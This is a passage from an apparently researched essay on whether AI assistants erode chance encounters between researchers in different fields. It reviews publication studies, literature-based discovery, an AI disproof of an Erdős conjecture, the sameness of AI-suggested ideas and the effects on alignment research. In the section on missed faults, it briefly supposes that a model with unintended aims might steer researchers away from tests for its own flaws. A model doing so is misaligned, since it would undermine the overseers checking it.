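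Health and life sciences at first seemed to confirm the worry, since their papers became more alike much faster after 2022. But the cause was mostly boilerplate. Journals had begun to require standard passages on licensing, data access and who did what, so papers had more phrases in common whatever their subject. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these phrases, most of the decline went away. (The contribution statements that made Bianchini and Coroama's study possible are among the passages that made papers look more alike.)

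Authors don't seem to be working in smaller groups either. In nearly every discipline and region, the average number of co-authors kept to its earlier trend, which was usually upward. The main exception was computer science in Asia, where teams began to grow faster.

These results are reassuring, but the test could only have detected fairly large changes. It used eleven data points, one per year, and only three came after 2022. For life sciences, the margin of error includes a decline in variety after 2022 almost as steep as the decline in computer science before then. Failing to find a break is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, and the "not yet" in the title is appropriate.

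### How the results can all be true

Suppose 100 biologists, who each study a different organism, each publish an extra paper in 2025 that uses the same image-recognition software to count cells in microscope pictures. Zheng and colleagues would record each biologist as entering computer science for the first time. Each paper cites both biology journals and computer science conferences, an unusual mixture that Ding and colleagues would score highly. The 100 papers also resemble each other far more than the biologists' other work does, so Hao and colleagues would find that AI papers cover less ground. And if each biologist ran the software alone instead of asking a specialist, fewer authors would share each task.

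Bekkerman and colleagues might not detect this. If 5 percent of a discipline's papers used AI as a method, only 1 in 400 random pairs would consist of two such papers, so even a marked similarity between them would hardly affect the average.

| Study | Who or what counts as using AI | What the study compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Papers that mention AI methods in the title or abstract | AI papers with other papers, 1980–2025 | AI papers cover less ground |
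| Ding and colleagues | Papers that apply, adapt or develop AI methods | AI papers with other papers, 2004–2024 | AI papers cite more unusual mixtures of sources |
| Zheng and colleagues | Scientists whose papers resemble AI writing | Scientists after 2022 with the earlier trend, and heavy with light users | More new fields and more outside collaborators |
| Bianchini and Coroama | Everyone after November 2022 | Teams after 2022 with earlier teams | Fewer authors share each task |
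| Bekkerman and colleagues | Everyone after 2022 | Disciplines after 2022 with the earlier trend | Mostly no change |

The results on team size also look contradictory, and the same reasoning helps explain them. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors than other papers on average. Most of the difference was among people who had never led a project, who averaged 1.99 per AI paper and 2.89 per other paper. Bekkerman and colleagues found that teams kept growing. Analysing an existing dataset probably takes fewer people than running a laboratory, so AI papers can have small teams while the average team grows. Smaller teams are still a concern for newcomers, who meet other researchers partly by joining projects.

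Zheng and colleagues, however, report that papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics after 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already concentrating science as a whole on fewer subjects. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found seems to apply to one growing type of research, though it could extend to science as a whole if that type keeps growing and displaces the rest.

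The last three studies in the table lack a good comparison group, which most of the research on buildings and conferences had. When the asbestos work moved some Paris labs, others stayed where they were and could be compared with them. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare the years after 2022 with a guess about what would have happened without it. That guess depends on which earlier years they use. Bianchini and Coroama drew their trend from 2018 to 2021, which includes two unusual pandemic years. Comparing heavy with light users doesn't solve the problem, because scientists choose how much to use AI.

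### What papers leave out

None of these studies measured informal talk, and papers are a poor record of it. For example, in their own paper's table of contributions, Bianchini and Coroama credit the idea to themselves, with limited help from ChatGPT and Claude. They mention their colleague's suggestion over coffee only in the acknowledgements. If a chatbot had made the same suggestion, the table would have looked much the same.

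Some losses could look like gains in publication data. Suppose a chemist wants to try a method from statistics. Before AI, the chemist might have consulted a statistician, who might have come away with an interesting problem. With an assistant, the chemist learns the method alone and publishes sooner. A study of publications would count this as more exploration because the chemist entered a new field, but it would miss the lost conversation. An increase in co-authors from other fields doesn't prove that chance meetings are thriving either, since researchers can search for collaborators.

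Any effect would also take time to appear. At Jussieu, new neighbours took at least two years to start publishing more together. If researchers began having fewer chance conversations in 2024, once assistants had become a habit, the resulting drop in papers might not appear until 2026 or later, after the data in all five studies end.

Even then, any effects might be hard to see. The cancelled political science conference prevented dozens of partnerships without a detectable fall in the number of papers, presumably because researchers wrote other papers instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one paper in twenty starts with a chance encounter and that AI assistants prevent a fifth of those encounters. Then 1 percent of papers would be affected, and most of the researchers involved would write a different paper instead. Bekkerman and colleagues could not have detected a change that small.

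Acknowledgements may be the best place in a paper to look for informal help. Paul-Hus and colleagues counted the people thanked in them, and repeating that count for papers published before and after 2022 would give a more direct, though still partial, indication of whether researchers are getting less help from each other. The comparison would have to allow for changes in whom authors customarily thank, since some now thank chatbots as well as people.

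## Can an AI assistant supply the unexpected connection itself?

A researcher who stops talking to people in other fields may lose nothing if an AI assistant comes up with the same unexpected ideas. The best reason to expect this comes from work that predates chatbots. In 1986 Don Swanson, who taught at the University of Chicago's library school, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He got the idea by reading two sets of articles whose authors had apparently not read each other's work, without running an experiment.

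*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes how Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. Swanson then looked for articles that discussed those properties of blood but did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern, in which one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C. If neither literature cites the other and nobody cites them together, the link from A to C may appear nowhere in print, although anyone could look up both halves.

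A clinical trial followed within two years, and Swanson counted it as support in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). The trial's full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), supports the idea a little less strongly. Among patients who took fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from about 31 to 46 minutes, but only those with the primary form of the condition, which has no underlying disease, benefited. Five of 11 such patients on fish oil stopped having attacks during the tests, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The trial had only 32 patients, so it is encouraging but limited evidence for the idea.

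Swanson and Smalheiser had described six more examples by 1996. In one, Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, and more than 12 research groups later reported either a deficiency in patients or a benefit from supplements.

The number of possible links between specialities grows much faster than the number of specialities, which is a strong argument for AI assistants. A hundred specialities make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Nobody can arrange a meeting for every pair, but a language model has trained on text from nearly all the specialities.

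But most of those pairs have no useful connection, and somebody has to notice the ones that do. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) ranked everything that shared indirect links with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by one method and 1,512th by another. Swanson and Smalheiser's software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and an expert had to decide which of them were meaningful. Swanson found the fish oil connection by accident and developed the systematic method afterwards.

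### Doing without the other department

The most direct evidence that an AI assistant can stand in for a colleague from another speciality comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 of the company's professionals to develop ideas for real product needs. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs, chosen at random, had an AI assistant.

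When they worked without the AI assistant, people from research and development tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. Both groups proposed a more even mixture when they used the assistant. People who worked alone with the assistant also produced proposals about as good as those of pairs who worked without it.

That looks close to substitution, but the missing knowledge was fairly predictable. Everybody at a consumer goods company knows that a product has to work and sell. An assistant that fills in the side a person knows less about is useful, but it isn't bringing up a subject that neither side had thought of. Pairs with the assistant were also the most likely to produce the very best proposals, so the human colleague still seems to have added something.

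### Dots one unit apart

Mathematics is a better test, because an AI system has found a connection there that experts had missed for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring dots one unit apart, each dot has four nearest neighbours, which gives about 2*n* pairs.

Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance within the grid. The number 65, for example, equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a dot well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until that distance equals one unit, about 8*n* pairs are one unit apart. Other numbers give even more pairs, but the improvement grows extremely slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

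In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small gives more pairs than the conjecture allows when *n* is large enough.

The proof did connect two fields. Mathematicians can treat the dots of a grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems in algebraic number theory, and used theorems from that field to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew the theorems well but had not expected them to matter for dots on a plane.

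The two fields weren't complete strangers, though, since Erdős's own grid already relied on number theory. Nine mathematicians discuss why people missed the rest in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, thinks several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be worth the effort, and know the relevant theory. If each of these had a one in ten chance, independently of the others, only one mathematician in 10,000 would have met all four conditions. (The odds are invented.)

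A conversation with the right colleague could have changed some of those odds. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if somebody had brought experts like the nine together to look for one, they could have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to bring them together. Daniel Litt suggests that specialisation may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results in this way.

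Jacob Tsimerman, however, already had much of the crucial idea, because a colleague, Boris Alexeev, had suggested that he look for a counterexample using a family of number systems. He tried systems of limited complexity and got nowhere. He also thought of letting the complexity grow, which eventually worked, but such attempts take a long time and often fail. Sawin explains that the simpler approach gives Erdős's old result whichever system one chooses, so it gives no reason to expect that the harder version would do better. The model had the advantage of being able to keep going, and another casual suggestion from a colleague might not have helped Tsimerman.

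In Yaqub's classification this is a Mertonian discovery, in which someone solves the problem they were working on by an unexpected route. OpenAI supplied the question by giving the model a collection of Erdős problems, but nobody told the model to try number theory. A researcher with a well-defined problem can now hope for the same kind of help. The case provides less evidence about the other kinds of serendipity, in which the researcher solves a different problem or didn't have one to begin with.

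### When everybody gets the same idea

An unexpected idea is worth less to a field if everyone else's assistant suggests it too. People's ideas can become more alike even as each person's ideas improve, an effect known as homogenisation.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to each other than the unaided ones.

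GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users who tire of its ideas would often get similar ones from another company's model. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to open-ended requests, both within and across models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found something similar with research project ideas in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. They then repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick three blocks that would make a novel but feasible project, and collected 300 ideas from each model. A diversity score estimates how many of the 300 are effectively distinct. It would be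 1 if all the ideas were identical and 300 if no two shared a block.

| Way of asking | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 300 separate requests | 56.5 | 97.4 |
| One request for all 300 ideas | 197.9 | 182.7 |

A set of 300 random draws of three blocks scored 250.4. The two models' lists also overlapped far more than chance would predict. With separate requests, about 5 percent of the distinct combinations that either model proposed appeared on both lists. Two random lists of 300 would usually share none, because there are more than three million possible combinations.

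Researchers mostly use assistants as the first row describes. If 300 of them each ask for an idea in a private conversation, each may get a sensible suggestion, but none can see how many others got the same one. Claude's suggestions became more than three times as varied when it could take its earlier ones into account, so much of the repetition comes from the conversations being separate rather than from a shortage of ideas in the model. A provider could reduce the repetition by keeping track of what its assistant has already suggested to other people, if users were happy with that.

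The numbers probably overstate the problem for real users, who would describe their own projects and so get more varied answers. Artiles and colleagues also didn't ask 300 human researchers for ideas for comparison. People in one field read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so a researcher's colleagues might not offer much more varied ideas. The story experiment is older but still useful because it did include a human comparison.

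Variety can also shrink after the first suggestion. Artiles and colleagues gave ten ideas from each source to an automated system that refined them, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Only two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but eight of the ten reports were. For Gemini, the count rose from four to five. A human collaborator can also steer a project towards a favourite topic, but different collaborators have different favourites. In the simulations of problem-solving groups, such differences kept people searching long enough to find better answers.

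### Looking for distant ideas on purpose

If assistants tend to give familiar suggestions, developers can try to make them look beyond the researcher's own field. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Idea-Catalyst that does this. It breaks a problem into questions, searches the researcher's field to see which are still open, and rewrites those in general terms, without jargon. It then searches distant fields for answers. For example, it turned a question about how software can adapt in real time to very different users into one about how anybody adapts to varied partners and changing goals, and found work in psychology on how people swap roles during a joint task.

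A researcher has to do much the same rewriting when explaining a project to an outsider over lunch. The rewriting seems to matter for AI too. When Kargupta and colleagues simply asked the model to choose a field to borrow from, it drew on computer science for 947 of at most 1,200 ideas, even though the problems already came from computer science.

Researchers tested Idea-Catalyst on 400 published papers that had borrowed an idea from another field. They gave the system only the problem each paper addressed, and an AI judge compared its ideas with the published one. The judge considered Idea-Catalyst's top idea more novel than the paper's 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a simpler system that also searched both fields. Averaged over each system's top three ideas, Idea-Catalyst scored 21 percent higher than the simpler system on novelty and 16 percent higher on how insightful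 the borrowed concepts were, but its ideas were no more useful.

A fairly small model is unlikely to have had better ideas than the researchers behind these papers five times in six, so the judge was probably rewarding ideas that sounded novel. Six doctoral-level researchers who tried the system on their own problems were less impressed. They rated its ideas 3.2 out of 5 for novelty and 3.0 for usefulness, and complained that it was wordy. Some did find concepts they wanted to read more about, much as they might hope to at a good seminar.

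In the rest of their study, Artiles and colleagues looked for ideas that make sense but that nobody in the field is likely to have. They trained one model on which building blocks tend to appear together in papers, to measure whether a combination is coherent. They trained another on what kinds of blocks individual authors combine over their careers, to estimate how close each new combination is to the experience of any group of authors. The system looked for combinations that scored high on the first measure and low on the second. Its 300 ideas had a diversity score of 225.2, higher than that of any list from Claude or Gemini.

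They also tested whether the method could predict real research. They trained it only on papers from before 2025, had it choose 10,000 of about 1.1 million possible combinations, and looked for these in papers from 2025. Using coherence alone, it found 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared that year, compared with 21 expected by chance. But 733 of the 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 new combinations, it found 29. Giving some weight to what authors were unlikely to think of raised this to 40, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

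So about one suggestion in 250 matched a new combination that somebody published within a year. This is impressive as a forecast, though a researcher would have to read many suggestions to find a match. It is also an odd test of the method's main purpose, because a suggestion counts as a success only if people had the idea anyway. The test gives no credit for ideas that researchers would never have reached on their own. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that such ideas may take longer to appear.

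Human ratings of the ideas are inconclusive. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each scored one idea from every source. The system's ideas and Claude's tied at 4.03, random combinations got 3.75, and Gemini's got 3.68. But Claude had written up all the ideas, including the random ones, and a capable model can apparently make almost any three techniques sound like a research project. After the automated system ran experiments on the ideas, an AI judge judged the random combinations to be the worst. Two members of the team founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

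*Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of persuasive writing by testing for specific answers. Its test, SerenQA, uses a database of about 15 million medical entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and the known relationships between them. Each of its 1,529 questions has several correct answers. Wang and colleagues hid the most surprising fifth of these answers (or one, if there were only a few) by deleting the relationships that led to them. The model started from the remaining answers and moved through the database for up to three steps, choosing which connections to follow.

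They chose which answers to hide in three ways. In one, four language models ranked the answers. In another, six people, including three physicians, revised those rankings. The third used a formula:

*serendipity = α × relevance + β × novelty + γ × surprise*

Relevance measures how close the hidden answers are to the known ones in the database, novelty measures how little information the two share, and surprise measures how hard the hidden answers are to predict from the known ones. The formula's close agreement with the experts is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the weights α, β and γ came from fitting the formula to the experts' choices, and the experts had started from AI rankings.

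The best model, DeepSeek-V3, found 13.4 percent of the answers hidden by the formula and 9.5 percent of those hidden by the experts. When it had to summarise the known answers first, it found only 7.7 and 6.1 percent. Most of the other models also did better without a summary. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries lowered the scores.

These low scores are mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test confined them to one way of searching. A system that can disprove the unit distance conjecture might do far better. The formula also measures surprise relative to a database, not a person, so a drug three steps from the known answers may already be familiar to a pharmacist. Whether a connection is unexpected depends on who hears it, and a colleague can usually judge that fairly well.

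### What a colleague adds

Most current assistants only respond to questions, but developers could easily change this. An assistant could read a user's drafts overnight and suggest one idea from another field each morning. The difficulty is choosing that idea. If 1,024 candidates rank ahead of fish oil, most users will have switched the feature off long before it comes up. Colleagues choose well partly because they know what their listeners have read and what bores them. An assistant that stores years of a user's work could learn this too.

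Colleagues also know things that nobody has published. Artiles et al. note that publications leave out private reading, abandoned projects, failed attempts and unwritten know-how. Swanson and Smalheiser also distinguished public from private knowledge, and limited their method to public knowledge. Tsimerman's failed attempt was private until he described it in May 2026. Before then, a friend of his could have learned about it over dinner, but somebody asking an AI assistant could not. News of a failure more often saves people months, though in this case it might have discouraged the friend from an approach that turned out to work.

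Better models alone won't solve this, because they don't have access to the information they would need. Assistants could collect more of it if laboratories let them record meetings and read notebooks. The main obstacle would then be getting people's consent, and mathematicians who worry about rumours seem unlikely to give it.

A colleague has problems of their own, too. When William Earnshaw heard the talk on how chromosomes fold, he was already thinking about his laboratory's methods, so he recognised a use for them. Litt contrasts mathematicians, who pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, with AI systems that work through lists of problems. In an ordinary chat, only the user brings a problem. Developers could give an AI agent a long-running project and let it look for useful material in everything it reads, including conversations with other users. That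 would imitate a colleague's self-interest quite well, but researchers would have good reason to be careful about what they tell it.

Later collaboration is the hardest to replace. An assistant can already do much of a co-author's work, such as writing code, checking a proof or drafting a section. But unlike a human colleague, it can't lend a microscope, introduce a student to a former supervisor, or take what it has learned back to another department and start people there on a new problem. Future products may help by finding suitable collaborators, and Kargupta and colleagues suggest using their method to recommend people in other fields. Such recommendations may not be enough, though, since the booklet at the Harvard event was much less effective than sharing a room.

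An AI discovery can also bring together researchers from different fields. After the model disproved Erdős's conjecture, OpenAI asked mathematicians from several fields to check the proof. Wood and Arul Shankar, who both know number theory well, had never heard of the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues have since used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

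## What does this mean for AI alignment research?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers deliberate misuse. Alignment researchers use AI assistants to study AI itself, whereas most researchers use them to study other subjects, such as cells or prime numbers. An alignment researcher may ask a model how to find the faults in models like it.

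The field tried to depend less on private conversation well before chatbots arrived. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong, newcomers in 2017 could hardly learn alignment from public sources, and ideas spread mainly through conversations with a few researchers. Lightcone set up the AI Alignment Forum so that anyone could learn the main ideas by reading, and says that by 2020 many people could do so in 20 to 30 hours.

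Alignment researchers still meet in person a great deal. Constellation says in a job advertisement, *Program Coordinator (UX)*, that over 200 people from dozens of organisations use its shared office in Berkeley each week. London has had a similar office, LISA, since September 2023. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, the training organisation BlueDot Impact credits talks and casual conversations there with useful collaborations, though a page of testimonials is unlikely to include unhappy tenants. Lightcone, which runs an events campus in Berkeley, guesses that 1 percent, or ten, of the Bay Area's thousand most important conversations in 2025 took place at its events.

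Many newcomers enter alignment research through fellowships. One of these, MATS, pairs fellows with experienced researchers, and its largest intake so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Some fellows work with alignment teams at AI companies, such as Anthropic's, and these teams also publish results on their own blogs.

No study appears to have measured chance exchange among alignment researchers, with or without AI assistants. The closest evidence is a 2024 MATS survey of 72 former fellows. Of these, 63 percent had met a research collaborator through the programme, and 82 percent considered their peers a significant part of its value or the most valuable part. One described learning about the field from seminars, peers and parties as "an osmosis process" that was hard to credit to specific people. Fewer than half of the former fellows replied, and those who had made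 useful contacts may have been more likely to reply.

The field is also becoming too large to rely on the personal contact it began with. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and counted 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. A keen researcher could have read all of the 2020 papers, but reading all of the 2025 papers would mean about 25 a week. People therefore need a colleague, a forum or an AI assistant to choose for them. LessWrong's front page now has a feed based on each reader's predicted interests. Lightcone, which runs the site, admits that the feed shows too many old posts. This is annoying for anyone following a debate, but it may help readers come across ideas they weren't looking for.

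### The gap between safety and ethics

Alignment research is closely related to AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often researchers in the two fields work together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, used keywords from both subjects. This may overstate the overlap, since a paper needed only one keyword from each list to count.

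Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, safety or ethics. If authors had chosen partners at random, it would have been about half. But the calculation seems to leave out everybody who had published on both subjects, because the separate figures for safety and ethics authors, 73.5 and 68.2 percent, produce an overall figure of 83.1 percent only if every author counted belongs to one camp or the other. Authors who had published on both made up 51 percent of the network, which included only people with at least two papers. They are also the people most likely to connect the camps, so leaving them out probably makes the camps look more isolated than they are.

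The gap is more moderate when measured by chains of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller paired authors from the safety camp with authors from the ethics camp and found that five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same people, the figure was 21.5 percent.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also write that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the figure was 86.4 percent, so this mostly reflects the whole network, where a few prolific people connect almost everyone. Losing them would also reduce contact within each camp.

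People can also learn from each other without writing papers together. But fewer than 9 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count used any ethics vocabulary in their abstracts, which gives some reason to doubt that safety researchers learn much from ethics. Silva defined safety narrowly, though, and put most work on social bias under ethics, so some separation between the two was inevitable.

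Silva gives an example of what safety researchers could miss. Several papers found that methods for making language models less toxic, or for training them to behave well, harm some groups of users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers work on these methods, but the papers presented the harm as an ethics problem.

Somebody building a toxicity filter might hear about this from an ethics researcher over lunch. The finding is also published, but in a literature that person may not follow, much as specialists in Raynaud's syndrome didn't follow the research on fish oil. An AI assistant was probably trained on both literatures and could mention the problem without being asked, so AI assistants may do more to close this gap than to widen it. They also didn't create the gap, which Roytburg and Miller trace to different intellectual traditions and to a long-running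 dispute about whether distant risks distract from present harms.

### Nine agents on one problem

An experiment at Anthropic shows what can happen when a whole research team thinks alike. It concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a central problem in alignment. Researchers study this with two AI models, a weak one that stands in for the human and a strong one that learns from it. In the experiment, the weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. The strong model had to learn from those judgements and still end up better than the weak model.

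The score measures how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved:

*score = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)*

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 percent right, the best possible is 80 percent and the strong model reaches 65 percent, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. (These percentages are invented.)

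In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans were adjusting earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their scores without limit.

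Each agent worked separately but could post findings on a shared forum and download the others' code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. The directions were deliberately vague. One agent was told to use tools for looking inside a model, and another to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents received no starting directions.

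To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. One family was self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and another was filtering the data. They then calculated the entropy of the team's ideas at each point:

*entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working on a given family, and the sum covers all the families in use. The result is zero if everyone is doing the same thing and rises as the agents spread out. These are some possible values for nine agents:

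| How the nine agents are spread | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 |
| Six in one family, three in another | 0.92 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 |

The agents without directions quickly converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Their final score was a little below 0.7, almost three times the human result. The agents with directions kept exploring a wider range of methods and improved faster, finishing at 0.97.

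There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. Both teams apparently had the forum, in which case sharing findings didn't prevent the second team from converging. Sharing may even have encouraged its members to copy each other, as the simulated problem-solvers did in Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups. But nine copies of one model might have settled on the same ideas without any contact. A third team with neither directions nor a forum would have helped separate these explanations.

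Nine vague suggestions were an easy way to add variety, but Claude was worse at providing it. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and these also clustered around self-training. Human researchers usually begin with different ideas because they have different training and have happened to talk to different people. If they all ask the same assistant where to begin, they could lose some of that advantage.

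In the early trials, the agents did better when they could browse a full copy of everyone's findings than when they had a search tool. Keyword searches returned roughly what the agents had asked for, while browsing led them to useful findings that they wouldn't have known to look for. Wen and colleagues compare this to the way researchers who read broadly find connections that a targeted search misses. They did not confirm the result at full scale, but it suggests that AI agents doing research may also need to come across findings they didn't ask for.

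A high score on one problem doesn't guarantee a useful method. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best made the strong model worse at programming. Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems with which it trains its products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. (Anthropic's short account refers to this as the most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78.)

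### When everyone misses the same thing

Part of alignment research is looking for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Only one person needs to think of the right test to find such a fault, so a community benefits when its members overlook different things.

As an invented example, suppose ten researchers each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking a fault in a model. If they think independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose they all rely on the same AI assistant, which has only a 10 percent chance of overlooking the fault. Each researcher is now less likely to miss the fault, but the chance that they all miss it has risen to 10 percent. If just one of the ten works without the assistant, that chance falls to 3 percent.

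The same could happen in any field, but in alignment the assistant may have the fault that researchers are looking for. If training has given a model a bad habit that it can't recognise, the model may fail to suggest a test for that habit. A model with aims that its developers did not intend might steer people away from the right test. These are possibilities that researchers have not observed in the field. Consulting models from several companies would help if the models had different blind spots, but they often give similar answers to open-ended questions.

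It is also unclear how many alignment researchers rely on assistants this heavily. Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that they took many of their questions to Claude first, but there seems to be no comparable figure for the whole field.

The example also exaggerates how independently people think. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed close-knit networks and shared jargon in the AI safety community, and a risk that its members would all come to think alike.

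The conference papers are also concentrated on a few subjects. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted, 72 percent were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into behaving badly). Only 28 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. A lot of the field's work isn't published at conferences, including Wen and colleagues' report, which appeared on a company blog. Still, people who read the same forum and share an office may already have many of the same blind spots, and an AI assistant could sometimes suggest something that none of their colleagues would.

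### More ideas than people

Losing a few unexpected ideas would matter less if alignment researchers already had more ideas than they could use. Wen and colleagues believe they do, with "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They hope agents will take over well-defined problems and leave people free for vaguer and riskier ones. Tao, by contrast, considers good problems scarce in mathematics. If Wen and colleagues are right about alignment, help with carrying out existing ideas may be worth more than new ideas from chance conversations.

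But a long list of ideas can still lack an important one, and somebody has to decide which ideas to pursue. Wen and colleagues also expect the main difficulty to shift from thinking of ideas to designing good ways to evaluate them. Outsiders could help design those evaluations. In Silva's count, about 10 percent of ethics papers used studies of people, compared with about 1 percent of safety papers, and about 5 percent used audits, compared with about 0.4 percent. A safety researcher who needs to know how a system affects its users could learn a lot from someone who has run such a study.

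AI may also bring in people who would never have visited an office in Berkeley. Lightcone reports that chatbots send hundreds to thousands of visitors to LessWrong every day, and some of these visitors presumably know things that regular members don't. But new content on the site more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. Moderators now have to look for promising newcomers among what Lightcone calls "huge mountains of slop".

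LessWrong has since tightened its rules. Authors must put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts with too much AI text outside those blocks. First-time users may include almost no AI text. Established members have a little more freedom in practice. When one worried that the rules would apply to several of his popular posts, which he had written with substantial help from AI, the moderators replied that those were fine.

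The moderators have good reason to be strict, but the rules limit how much AI can help an outsider join the discussion. Newcomers can still use an assistant to learn the subject and then write their own posts. They may find it harder to get to know people. Even among the former MATS fellows, who had already spent time with other alignment researchers, 46 percent said they would benefit from more connections to possible collaborators.

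## What keeps people from different fields in contact?

Organisers can get researchers from different fields to talk, and even to apply for funding together, by deciding who sits with whom. It is much harder to show that the researchers then do better work. Most remedies have, at best, been shown to lead to contact, and the newest ones, which respond to AI, have hardly been tested.

### Choosing who sits together

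The best evidence comes from the Scialog conferences, run by an American funder, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA). Each brings together about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones for three days. They talk in groups of about ten and in groups of three or four, then form small teams and write proposals for funding. An algorithm assigns the discussion groups, mixing disciplines and methods and, where possible, separating people who already know each other.

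*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied 254 participants at four of these conferences. Among pairs who had never met, roughly one in seven (0.15) applied together if they had shared a small group, compared with one in sixty (0.017) if they hadn't but could have under a different schedule. A small-group session lasts only half an hour, yet it had a much larger effect than 90 minutes in the same room did at the Harvard event.

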